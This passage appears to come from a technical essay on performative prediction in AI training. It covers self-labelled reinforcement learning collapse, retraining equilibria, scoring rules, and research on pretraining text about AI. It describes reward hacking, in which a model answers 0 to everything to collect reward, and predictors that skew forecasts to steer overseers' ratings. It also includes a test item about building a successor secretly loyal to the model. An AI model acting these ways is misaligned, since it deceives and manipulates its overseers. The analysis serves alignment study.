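Even when the individual training steps are good, the result may not be. After 20 steps of training on its own votes, the model's majority vote was right on 77.2% of 500 test problems, up from 74.7%, while training on the true answers raised it to 84.5%. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

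### Collapse, and what delays it

With longer training, the votes can become unrelated to the correct answers. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, the model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance reached by training on true answers. Its reward then jumped while its accuracy collapsed, because it had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

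*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions that, after 846 steps, answered 0 both to a question about dissolving sucrose and to one about a spinning wheel. Its working contained the right answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but all its attempts gave the same final answer, 0, so each earned the full reward, which makes always answering 0 an equilibrium.

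Several measures delay the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO with its true answers, and this was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on every test set.
- **Easier questions.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO kept the model improving through three passes over the data. Choosing questions by how strongly the votes agreed worked without any true answers.
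- **Fewer questions.** He and colleagues saw no collapse within 600 steps on 32 or 128 questions, but consistent collapse on 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon becomes unanimous on a small set, after which all attempts earn the same reward and learning stops.
- **Rephrased questions.** Accuracy of the votes fell sharply under plain majority voting but stayed stable in *Co-rewarding* (2025), which checks labels against reworded versions of each question.

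None of the last three removes the bad equilibrium. A model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to a rephrased question. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps on the full set.

Labels from a frozen copy of the original model break the loop because they don't depend on the current policy. In the earlier formula, s falls to zero, but R becomes the original model's vote instead of the truth. Shafayat and colleagues found training on frozen labels stable and about as effective as training on fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen labels, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced far less of the true update.

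A check that is easier than the task is a better source of independent information. He and colleagues trained models to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. The accuracy of the rewards dipped around step 200, as the policy tried to exploit the checker, then recovered, and the models kept improving. Arithmetic constrains this checker, but there is no comparably easy way to check whether an overseer would approve of an answer.

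Reward models can train on their own scores too. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the reward model first learns from human preferences and then scores the policy's new answers. Further training raises the scores of above-average answers and lowers those of below-average ones. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. But the new labels come from the model's own scores, so by the reasoning above they can't reliably correct the model if its scores drift.

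### Overseers who act on the forecast

In the cases so far, the forecast has replaced the overseer's judgment. An overseer may instead use the forecast to decide what to do, and economists have found that doing so can make the forecast uninformative.

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) considers a central bank that sets policy using private forecasts of inflation. The paper's model has sluggish prices and shocks to supply and demand, but a simpler example shows the difficulty. Suppose the target is 2%, and forecasters can see a shock that would add one point to inflation. The bank cannot see the shock, so it tightens policy enough to lower inflation by k points for every point the forecast is above 2%. Forecasters allow for this, so their forecast exceeds the target by 1/(1 + k) points, which is half a point at k = 1 and a tenth of a point at k = 9.

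The better the policy works, the less the bank can learn from the forecast. At k = 9, a bank that misreads the forecast by 0.1 points sets policy wrong by 0.9 points. A bank that kept the forecast at exactly 2% would see the same number after every shock and could not know how much to tighten. It would then miss the target, and the 2% forecast would be wrong. Bernanke and Woodford show that strict targeting of this kind typically has no rational-expectations equilibrium, and that looser forecast-based rules are especially likely to have several. They conclude that the bank needs its own model of the economy.

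Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, find a related problem when a company's board uses the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. Suppose a replacement would add 20 to the company's value, and the board wants one only if the company is worth less than 60 without it. Traders know the company's value and anticipate the board's decision. A company worth 50 then trades at 70 because traders expect a replacement, which is the same price as a company worth 70 where they expect none. The board therefore cannot tell from the price alone whether to replace the chief executive.

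A board that knows only the price has no consistent way to act. If two companies shared a price, the board would have to treat them alike, but then their values would differ, and so would their prices. If every company had its own price, the board could work out each company's value from its price and act as it wished, but then the companies worth 50 and 70 would again share a price. Bond and colleagues suggest that in practice trading would break down.

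The board can use the price safely if its own estimate is never off by as much as 10, because it can then tell 50 from 70. But if the estimate is only slightly more accurate than that, there can also be equilibria in which the board intervenes too often. Traders who expect needless replacements raise the prices of companies just above the threshold. Those companies then have the same prices as others whose values are closer to theirs than 50 is to 70. The board cannot tell these companies apart, so it makes the needless replacements that traders expected.

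Bond and colleagues suggest that the board could watch several securities, publish its own information, or set up a market that pays out if the board intervenes. The problem does not arise if intervention lowers the value of the security, as in a forced sale of a bank's assets, because each price then matches only one underlying value. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, add that speculators may have less incentive to trade on what they know when a government learns from prices.

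### Raters who see the predicted score

These results concern markets, so applying them to people who rate AI answers is an inference. The simplest risk is that raters move their scores towards the predicted score they are shown. Suppose a model predicts 70 for each of two answers that raters would otherwise score 60 and 80. If raters give the prediction half the weight, their scores become 65 and 75. This halves the difference, so detecting it amid the same random variation takes four times as many ratings.

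Developers could measure this pull by hiding the prediction from some raters, chosen at random. If the prediction is 70, and the average rating is 50 when the prediction is hidden and 62 when it is shown, then showing it moves the average 12 of the 20 points towards the prediction, and s is 0.6. Asking for a rating before showing the prediction would avoid the pull on that rating.

The board's problem appears when overseers repair answers as well as rate them. Suppose an editor rewrites drafts that would otherwise score below 60, each rewrite adds 20 points, and the approval model learns from ratings of the finished versions. A forecast of 70 could then mean a draft worth 70 that the editor will leave alone, or one worth 50 that she will rewrite. If she takes 70 as a sign that a draft is fine, she won't rewrite the one worth 50, and the forecast will be wrong. An editor who can judge drafts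 well can still use the score, but it will mislead one who relies on it because she can't. Training the model on ratings of the drafts before any rewriting would remove the ambiguity, because the forecast would no longer depend on what the editor does with it.

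## Which equilibrium learning reaches

The candour curve has self-fulfilling forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the starting forecast largely determines which one developers end up with. Suppose they retrain in rounds. In each round, the assistant acts on the current forecast until overseers' habits settle, and the resulting approval rate becomes the next forecast. The table shows two runs whose starting forecasts differ by ten points.

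| Rounds of retraining | Start at 0.55 | Start at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |

Every forecast that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and every forecast that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. These two ranges are the equilibria's basins of attraction. A forecast of exactly 0.6 would stay there, but the smallest error would send it toward 0.1 or 0.9. Forecasts near 0.6 move slowly. The first round lowers a forecast of 0.55 by only 1.2 points, so developers could easily think that the model had almost converged.

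### When retraining has to converge

Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which repeated retraining always leads to the same stable model. It depends on three numbers:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data respond to the model. If the model's parameters move a distance d, the data move at most εd. The distance between two sets of data is the least work it would take to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of earth.
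- Joint smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss has anywhere. If γ is above zero, the loss is shaped like a bowl, with no flat stretches.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

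For a single approval rate and squared error, β and γ both equal 2, and ε is the steepest slope of the response map, ignoring sign. Retraining must therefore converge if this steepest slope is below 1. If it is 0.5, a gap of 40 points shrinks to less than one point within six rounds. The candour curve must fail this condition because it has three self-fulfilling forecasts, and the theorem allows only one.

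Retraining can go wrong if any of the assumptions fails. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the data are y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to yθ, which is linear in θ. The loss is lowest at θ = −1 when y is positive and at θ = 1 when y is negative. Retraining from any start except zero therefore ends up alternating between 1 and −1, however small ε is.

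Reward models come close to violating the same assumption. The usual loss for fitting them to pairwise choices has curvature P(1 − P), where P is the forecast probability of the labeller's choice. This is 0.25 when the two scores are equal but only 0.007 when they are five points apart. A penalty on large scores would keep the curvature above a fixed minimum, but a neural network's loss would still not be convex in the parameters.

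Perdomo and colleagues also consider the case where each round has a limited number of labels. The sensitivity then has to be below half the earlier limit, and the model ends up near the stable point, not exactly on it. The number of labels the guarantee requires can grow exponentially with the number of features.

### E-stability

George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja's textbook *Learning and Expectations in Macroeconomics* (2001) offers a test that works on each equilibrium separately. Imagine that the forecast moves continuously towards the approval it produces:

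dp/dτ = f(p) − p,

where τ is a notional measure of time. An equilibrium is "expectationally stable", or E-stable, if this process returns to it after a small disturbance. For a single forecast, this happens when the slope of f minus one is negative. On the candour curve, the slope minus one is −0.6 at 0.1, 0.225 at 0.6 and −0.36 at 0.9, so the two outer equilibria are E-stable and the middle one is not.

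When there are several kinds of answer, testing each one alone can mislead. Suppose that one extra point in the forecast for candour raises approval of candour by 0.7 points and of jokes by 0.5, and that one extra point in the forecast for jokes raises approval of jokes by 0.7 points and of candour by 0.5. Each kind has a slope below one on its own, but if both forecasts rise by a point, both approval rates rise by 1.2 points, so the equilibrium is unstable. In general, stability requires all eigenvalues of the table of responses, which measure the slope along such combinations, to have real parts below one.

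Evans and Honkapohja use the test because it applies to people who learn from a growing set of data, as in least-squares regression. Each new observation changes their estimate less than the last, so random errors average out and the estimate comes to follow the equation above. Such learners can settle on an E-stable equilibrium but, under fairly general conditions, not on an unstable one.

Developers who pooled all past ratings with equal weight would be learners of this kind. If their forecast started at 0.55, it would still be near 0.46 after 100 rounds and would take roughly 100,000 rounds to fall to 0.15. Developers who used only the latest ratings would reach 0.15 in 12 rounds.

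### Smaller steps

Developers can also move the forecast only part of the way in each round, by a fixed share α of the gap between forecast and approval:

new forecast = p + α(f(p) − p).

This doesn't move the equilibria, because the forecast stops changing only when f(p) = p, but it changes how the forecast approaches them. Near an equilibrium where f has slope s, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + α(s − 1).

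If approval of the overused joke falls by two points for each point added to the forecast, the multiplier is 1 − 3α. With full retraining (α = 1) it is −2, so the forecast overshoots by more each time. At α = 0.5 it is −0.5, and the overshoots shrink toward zero. At α = 1/3 the forecast reaches the equilibrium in one step. The forecast converges only if α is below two thirds, and at exactly two thirds it alternates between the same two values.

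The equilibrium is E-stable throughout, since the slope minus one is −3. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem about small gradient steps does not cover this case, because for squared error it requires a sensitivity below one half. It also does not distinguish a slope of −2, where small steps can converge, from a slope of 2, where they cannot.

In the candour example, smaller steps don't change which equilibrium the forecast reaches. At the 0.6 border, the multiplier is 1 + 0.225α, which is above one for every positive α, so smaller steps only slow the forecast's movement away from the border. A forecast that starts at 0.55 still ends at 0.1. Removing the bad equilibrium requires changing the response map.

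### Noise

Developers estimate approval rates from samples, so near the border sampling error can matter more than the starting point. Suppose the forecast is 0.62, just inside the upper basin, and developers collect 100 ratings per round. The standard error is about five percentage points, so the next forecast has roughly a 30% chance of falling below 0.6. With 10,000 ratings, the chance is negligible.

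If developers keep retraining on the latest ratings alone, sampling noise keeps disturbing the forecast. It stays near one equilibrium until a run of unrepresentative samples carries it across the border. On the candour curve, a rough calculation with 100 ratings per round suggests the forecast would stay near 0.9 for a few thousand rounds and near 0.1 for many millions. With ten ratings per round, it would probably leave 0.9 within about a hundred rounds. The high equilibrium is easier to leave because it is closer to the border and the pull back towards it is weaker.

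So over a long enough period, the noisy learner spends nearly all its time at 10% approval, even if it started at 90%. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved a similar result in 1993 for populations playing simple coordination games, in which players occasionally choose at random. As these random choices become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at the equilibrium that takes more of them to leave, even if everyone would earn more at the other one. Escapes can also improve the outcome, as in versions of Sargent's inflation example with continuing noise, where the government occasionally escapes to low inflation for a while.

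Chance has the most influence when the feedback isn't tied to an outside standard. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on rewards it chose itself. After each answer, the model received a follow-up question asking for a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. All 60 runs started with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but half used one wording of the reward question and half used another.

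The runs produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, one became a Party loyalist, another produced strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as a complete and well-structured draft. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, while trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, but the results fit the earlier analysis of labels copied from the forecast, where almost any forecast can confirm itself and small accidents early in training can determine which one does.

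### Several learners at once

Several developers may train assistants on ratings from the same public. Suppose four assistants use the same joke, and each extra point in any one developer's forecast lowers approval of the joke everywhere by half a point. A developer experimenting alone would measure a slope of −0.5 and expect retraining to converge. But if all four retrain together, the effects add up to a slope of −2. Their forecasts then swing more widely each round, unless each developer moves its forecast less than two thirds of the way toward the newly measured approval.

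Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that learning can fail to converge when several decision makers predict the same outcome and all their predictions influence it. The predictions converge to a stable and optimal point if the decision makers update cautiously enough, but can become chaotic in the mathematical sense if they update too fast. Some then never settle into a repeating pattern, and small differences in their starting points can lead to quite different paths, so even someone who knew the rules exactly could not forecast the predictions for long.

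### When the policy changes its own rewards

The calculations so far treat the approval model as the learner. In performative reinforcement learning, which Mandal and colleagues introduced in 2023, the learner is the policy, and using it changes both the rewards and the consequences of each action. Retraining means finding the best policy for the environment that the previous policy produced. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one for the environment it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more in the environment that other policy would produce.

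An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Let c be the share of an assistant's answers that are candid. Overseers approve of 60% of soothing answers, whatever the value of c. They approve of a share 0.2 + 0.7c of candid answers, which rises with c because they get used to candour. The assistant is trained to maximise its approval rate plus an entropy bonus, weighted by 0.35, that rewards varied answers.

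| | Candid answers | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable policy, which retraining reaches | 43% | 56% |
| Optimal policy | 93% | 83% |

Retraining does not reach the better policy because each round treats the overseers' tastes as fixed. It therefore ignores the approval that candour would win once people were used to it. A different starting point would not help, because only one policy is stable here.

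Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier methods all aimed at stable policies, including a 2024 method by Rank and colleagues for environments that adjust gradually, as overseers' habits would. Chen and Huang's method is the first that provably reaches an optimal policy with a polynomial amount of computation. It tries pairs of slightly different policies, lets the environment respond to each, and uses the differences in total reward to estimate which changes would help. It then moves the policy partway towards the one it estimates to be best, while keeping the probability of every action above a fixed minimum.

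Their proof requires each situation to come up often enough and the entropy bonus to outweigh the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The candour example shows why a condition like this is needed. Without the bonus, average approval is 0.6 − 0.4c + 0.7c². It is 60% with no candour and 90% with complete candour, but it falls at first as c rises from zero. A method that starts from an always-soothing policy and makes only small changes that raise approval would therefore stay there. A bonus weight of 0.35 prevents this, but approval then ends at 83% instead of 90%.

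If overseers instead came to like soothing answers more the more they heard, the same method would lead to those.

### Which traits spread

Training can also spread habits that nobody chose to reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, examines which training pressures make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring those pressures, and tests it on several training set-ups. Apollo Research argues that these measurements give researchers a common way to compare and test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative.

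A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which George Price devised in the 1970s to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. In its simplest form, selection changes the average level of a trait in proportion to the covariance between the trait and success. If a share q of answers has a trait, and those answers earn D more reward on average than the rest, the covariance is

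q(1 − q)D.

The formula applies whether or not the trait causes the extra reward. Suppose raters approve of 70% of long answers and 50% of short ones, whether or not they flatter, but 80% of long answers flatter and 20% of short ones do. If half of all answers are long, raters approve of 66% of flattering answers and 54% of the others. Flattery then spreads, even though it earns no approval by itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* calls such traits hitchhikers and distinguishes them from reward hacking because the reward function need not target them.

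If q is zero, the covariance is also zero, so selection cannot increase a trait that never appears. A rare trait also grows slowly. For the same advantage D, selection increases a trait found in half of all answers about 25 times faster than one found in 1% of them. An assistant that starts out candid 1% of the time may therefore take a long time to become more candid, even if overseers currently like candour, and they may stop liking it in the meantime.

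### Starting points and text about AI

A model's behavior at the start of approval training depends on pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns to predict text. That text includes a good deal about AI, and much of this describes AI behaving badly. The researcher Alex Turner calls the possibility that models learn to behave badly from such descriptions "self-fulfilling misalignment".

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They pretrained four language models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents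 and well in the other's. The documents included news stories, research papers and science fiction.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions, drawn from articles. The researchers wrote no documents for a second set, drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

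| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, and they worked better than removing the subject. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions. All four models then went through the same post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action on 9% of the article questions, against 34% for the model with ordinary text. The model with added bad examples also ended up better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model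 has already learned to represent it.

Developers could use this method without starting training again. Adding the good examples only in about the last 1% of base training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. The method lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by two to four points.

In this research, text forecasts how AI systems will behave, and a model that learns from the forecast may behave that way, whereas the approval model in the candour example forecasts how overseers will rate behaviour. The only connection between the two loops is that pretraining could determine which basin a policy starts in. Tice and colleagues tested only the link from text to behaviour. To close the loop, people would have to write about the new model's behaviour, and later models would have to train on what they wrote.

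Before these experiments, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had argued that the danger was small. Critics had warned that its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems deceive their developers, might teach future systems to do so. (The question about the successor is based on a passage from it.) The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that pretraining is "a minority influence over the overall alignment of the model" and that post-training matters much more. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, not like a robot in a film. Even its faults, such as sycophancy, look more like products of what post-training rewarded.

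The group's best evidence is a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Training Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks made it cheat more. But almost any later training that addressed its behaviour removed most of the effect, even though fine-tuning on such documents gives them more influence than they would have in the middle of a huge pretraining set. AI Futures Project also expects post-training to matter more as developers devote a larger share of their computing power to it. One reader objected that a model might still fall back on characters learned in pretraining in situations that post-training had not covered.

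The later results partly support each side. Post-training erased the harm from the added bad examples, as the group would have expected, but a 25-point benefit from the good examples remained. The group had also suggested that if bad stories could make models worse, good ones should make them better. It is unclear how much of the benefit would remain after post-training at a leading laboratory, because the models were small, each condition had one pretraining run, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. The safety data used in post-training also dealt mainly with misuse by people, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking by the model.

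### Selection by private information

When people choose by guessing what others will do, small differences in what they know can leave only one equilibrium. Carlsson and van Damme showed this in 1993 for what they called global games, and Morris and Shin popularized the idea in 1998 by applying it to currency crises.

Overseers ordinarily need not guess what other overseers will do, but labellers have reason to if a company pays them partly for agreeing. Let x be the usefulness of an assistant's criticism and l the share of labellers who mark it up. Suppose marking it up, or "joining", pays x + l − 1 more than marking it down. If x is above 1, joining pays more whatever the others do, and if x is below 0, it always pays less. If x is between 0 and 1 and everybody knows its value, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does. At x = 0.4, joining pays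 0.4 more than marking down if everyone else joins and 0.6 less if nobody else does.

Now suppose each labeller sees x with a small private error. Someone who reads it as slightly below 0 will not join. Someone who reads it as exactly 0 expects about half the others to have lower readings and therefore to stay out. At most half will join, so joining would pay at most 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and she stays out too. The same reasoning then applies to people with slightly higher readings, and it continues upwards until joining breaks even:

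x + 0.5 − 1 = 0, or x = 0.5.

The argument also works downwards from readings above 1, where everyone joins, and stops at the same point. So the labellers mark the criticism up if x is above one half and down if it is below. This need not be the best result for them. At x = 0.4 they would all gain if they all joined, but none can count on the others to join.

The argument needs each labeller to be unsure how her reading compares with other people's, and public information weakens that uncertainty. Morris and Shin worked out how much is too much. Let α be the precision of the public information and β the precision of each private reading, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a single equilibrium whatever the public information says as long as

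α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)) ≤ 2π.

If private errors are typically 0.1 and public errors 0.2, the left side is about 3.5, which is below 2π (about 6.3). If public errors are also typically 0.1, the left side is 67, and several equilibria are then possible if the public information puts x near one half.

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) raises a further objection, that public information often comes from private information, as when a market price reflects what traders know. In its model, as private information becomes more precise, the price becomes more precise even faster. Making the private errors very small therefore brings back several equilibria. Showing labellers the average rating so far, or an approval model's prediction, could have a similar effect.

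Shared rating guidelines are also public information. If every labeller learns from them roughly how useful criticism is, each can guess what the others have concluded, and the group may settle on marking candour up or marking it down. A clear worked example of a candid answer could tip the group towards marking candour up if it shows a high mark, or down if it shows a low one, even if both versions of the guidelines described the assistant equally accurately.

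In practice, the difference between public and private information may be smaller than the theory implies. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested a version of Morris and Shin's currency model in the laboratory in 2004. Participants used threshold strategies with both kinds of information, and public information did not make the outcome noticeably harder to predict. It made participants somewhat more willing to join the attack, which was the more profitable equilibrium for them in that game.

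## Predictors that choose the forecast for its effect

Retraining moves a forecast towards the approval that the last forecast produced, so the learner drifts into a good or a bad equilibrium without comparing them. A predictor that knows the response map and is scored for accuracy can instead work out how much approval each possible forecast would produce and choose the one that scores best. This predictor uses its influence over overseers, and the forecast it chooses will usually be wrong.

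### What a proper score rewards

A scoring rule gives a forecaster S(p, i) points when the forecast was p and the outcome turns out to be i. Let S(p, q) be the average score of forecast p when the true probabilities are q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q,

so that nobody can gain, on average, by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, is strictly proper, and language models train on the same quantity with its sign reversed. The quadratic score is strictly proper too. For yes-or-no outcomes it ranks forecasts by their squared error.

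The definition takes for granted that q stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. If the forecast has influence, q becomes f(p), and the score-maximising forecast is the p with the highest S(p, f(p)). For a single approval rate and squared error, it is the p that minimises

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first part measures the forecast's inaccuracy. The second measures how unpredictable individual ratings are, and is largest when half of them are approvals. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the first part, but one that influences the ratings can also reduce the second by pushing the approval rate towards 0 or 100%.

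Suppose 0.7 is the only self-fulfilling forecast of approval for some kind of answer, and each extra point of forecast adds 0.3 points of approval.

| Forecast | Approval that follows | Inaccuracy, squared | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.71 | 0.703 | 0.0000 | 0.2088 | 0.2088 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.0110 | 0.1900 | 0.2010 |
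| 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.0441 | 0.1659 | 0.2100 |

The best-scoring forecast is 0.85, which is 10.5 points too high. A forecast of certain approval is 21 points too high but scores as well as the accurate one. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily, but it also favors a forecast that is too high. Its best-scoring forecast here is about 0.79, after which approval is about 73%.

The second row of the table shows why a slightly inaccurate forecast can do better than an accurate one. Moving the forecast from 0.70 to 0.71 creates a gap of 0.007, which is only about 0.00005 when squared. The gain from more predictable ratings is 0.0012, over twenty times as large. Starting from a self-fulfilling forecast, a small misreport adds very little error, so almost any influence on the ratings is enough to make one worthwhile.

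Oesterheld and colleagues prove this in general. For every strictly proper score and every forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response map on which that forecast is the only self-fulfilling one but not the best report. They also show that if the map is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is both self-fulfilling and strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

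For squared error, setting the derivative to zero gives the size of the error at any best forecast between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response map. If approval rises with the forecast, the predictor exaggerates, moving away from one half. If approval falls with the forecast, it understates. With a slope of −0.3 and the same fixed point, the best forecast is about 0.66, and approval is then about 71%.

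### Predictable is not the same as good

On the candour curve, the self-fulfilling forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 1 has a lower expected squared error, 0.054, because it brings approval to 94.6%.

This result favours candour only because of the shape of the invented curve. Flipping the curve so that the border between the basins lies at 0.4 instead of 0.6 changes the best forecast to 0, after which overseers approve 5.4% of candid answers. Retraining from 0.5 would have reached 90% on the flipped curve. The score favours whichever extreme the forecast can push overseers closer to, because near-unanimous ratings are easy to predict, and it does not account for whether candour helps anyone.

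A predictor that improves its total score in small steps also has different basins of attraction from a learner that retrains. On the original curve, its forecast climbs to 1 from any start above about 0.52 and falls to about 0.03 from any start below that. Developers who started at 0.55 would end up with approval near 95% if the predictor accounted for its influence, and at 10% if it did not.

In principle, we can distinguish the two kinds of predictor by comparing their forecasts with the ratings. In the example with a slope of 0.3, approval stays at 74.5% while the forecast stays at 85%. A learner that only fits the latest ratings would close that gap within a few rounds, so a persistent overestimate suggests that something is selecting forecasts for their effect. The test fails if the selected forecast is also accurate. For example, if a forecast of 100% really did produce 100% approval,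 there would be no gap to detect.

### How large the error can be, and a costly repair

The formula for squared error also limits how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. Because a forecast between 0 and 1 is never more than 0.5 from one half, the inaccuracy is at most half the steepest slope, L, of the response map. If L is 0.3, the error can be up to 15 percentage points. If L is below one, the best-scoring forecast is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the self-fulfilling one, or about 21 percentage points when L is 0.3.

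For other scores, the bound depends on G(p) = S(p, p), the average score of an accurate forecast. With two outcomes, the error at a best forecast between the extremes is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

G′ measures how much the predictor gains by changing what happens, and G″ measures how severely the score penalizes a misreport. To keep the error small, a designer needs G″ to be much larger than G′ at every p. The exponential G(p) = e^(kp) with a large k meets this condition, because G′/G″ is 1/k everywhere. Setting k = 100 keeps the error below one percentage point for any response map with a slope of at most one.

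The repair makes the penalty for misreporting very uneven. With k = 100, the penalty for a given small misreport is about 17 million times larger when the true rate is two thirds than when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and they suspect that an AI trained on such a score would predict badly wherever the penalty is small. They also prove that any rule that guarantees a small error has this problem, and that for a given amount of influence, the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

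The repair also does not stop the predictor from choosing among equilibria. Since e^(kp) rises with p, the predictor would pick a forecast just above 0.9 on the candour curve. Under the mirror-image rule, e^(−kp), it would pick one just below 0.1. So the person who designs the score determines which equilibrium the predictor picks, perhaps without noticing.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score can rule out misreports. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle instead of a line, and every proper score penalizes misreports too weakly in some direction. When the predictor's influence is small, the possible error is at least proportional to it. This matters for approval models because many rating schemes have more than two outcomes. A comparison that allows ties has three, and a five-star rating has five.

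To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated a predictor that maximised the quadratic score over five outcomes. They used 1,000 invented linear response maps, drawn at random, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The average distance between the forecast and the self-fulfilling forecast was 0.15. The position of the self-fulfilling forecast affected the error more than the strength of the influence did, although less consistently.

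### Stable can also mean worst

Much of the research on performative prediction treats the score-maximising forecast as the goal rather than a problem, because a decision maker usually wants low loss on the data that a model encounters. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that retraining can do as badly as possible by this standard. They construct problems in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model and can be arbitrarily far from the best one.

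Their construction uses a loss that isn't a proper score, but the same thing can happen with squared error. Suppose a forecast of p leads to an approval rate of f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). The slope is below one, so retraining converges to the only self-fulfilling forecast, 0.5. Its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast under f. Forecasts of 1 and 0 would bring 90% and 10% approval respectively, each with an expected squared error of 0.1.

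The slope of 0.8 lies in the range that Miller and colleagues identify as risky. Retraining converges at any slope below 1, but the total loss is guaranteed to be convex only for slopes up to 0.5, and only if the way the data shift meets a further condition. Between 0.5 and 1, retraining can converge smoothly to the worst available forecast.

How much it matters that a model is stable but not optimal depends on what the loss measures. If the loss measured harm to users, the optimal model would be the most desirable, and stopping at a stable one would be a failure. For a forecaster scored on accuracy, "optimal" means only that ratings became easy to predict. In this example, forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally optimal even though they have opposite effects.

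### Leap

In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a purer case, called Leap. A man stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his confidence that he will. Greaves asked how confident he should be.

Here f(p) = p, so every degree of confidence is self-fulfilling and his evidence rules none of them out. If he counts the effect of his belief, his expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is lowest at 0 and 1. He is then most accurate if he is certain, but certainty of success and certainty of failure are equally accurate. If he instead treats his present chance as fixed, no other belief would fit it better, so he keeps whatever confidence he started with. Greaves compared the results of several theories of rational belief, including an evidential and a causal one, in cases of this kind.

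Most people would tell the man to be certain of success because he wants to reach the other side. That reason concerns his aims, not the accuracy of his beliefs. An approval model is in a situation close to Leap if overseers approve of whatever they are used to. More data or better reasoning would not determine which forecast it should make, so the preference for one outcome over another has to come from the developers or from accidents of training.

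### Would ordinary training produce such a predictor?

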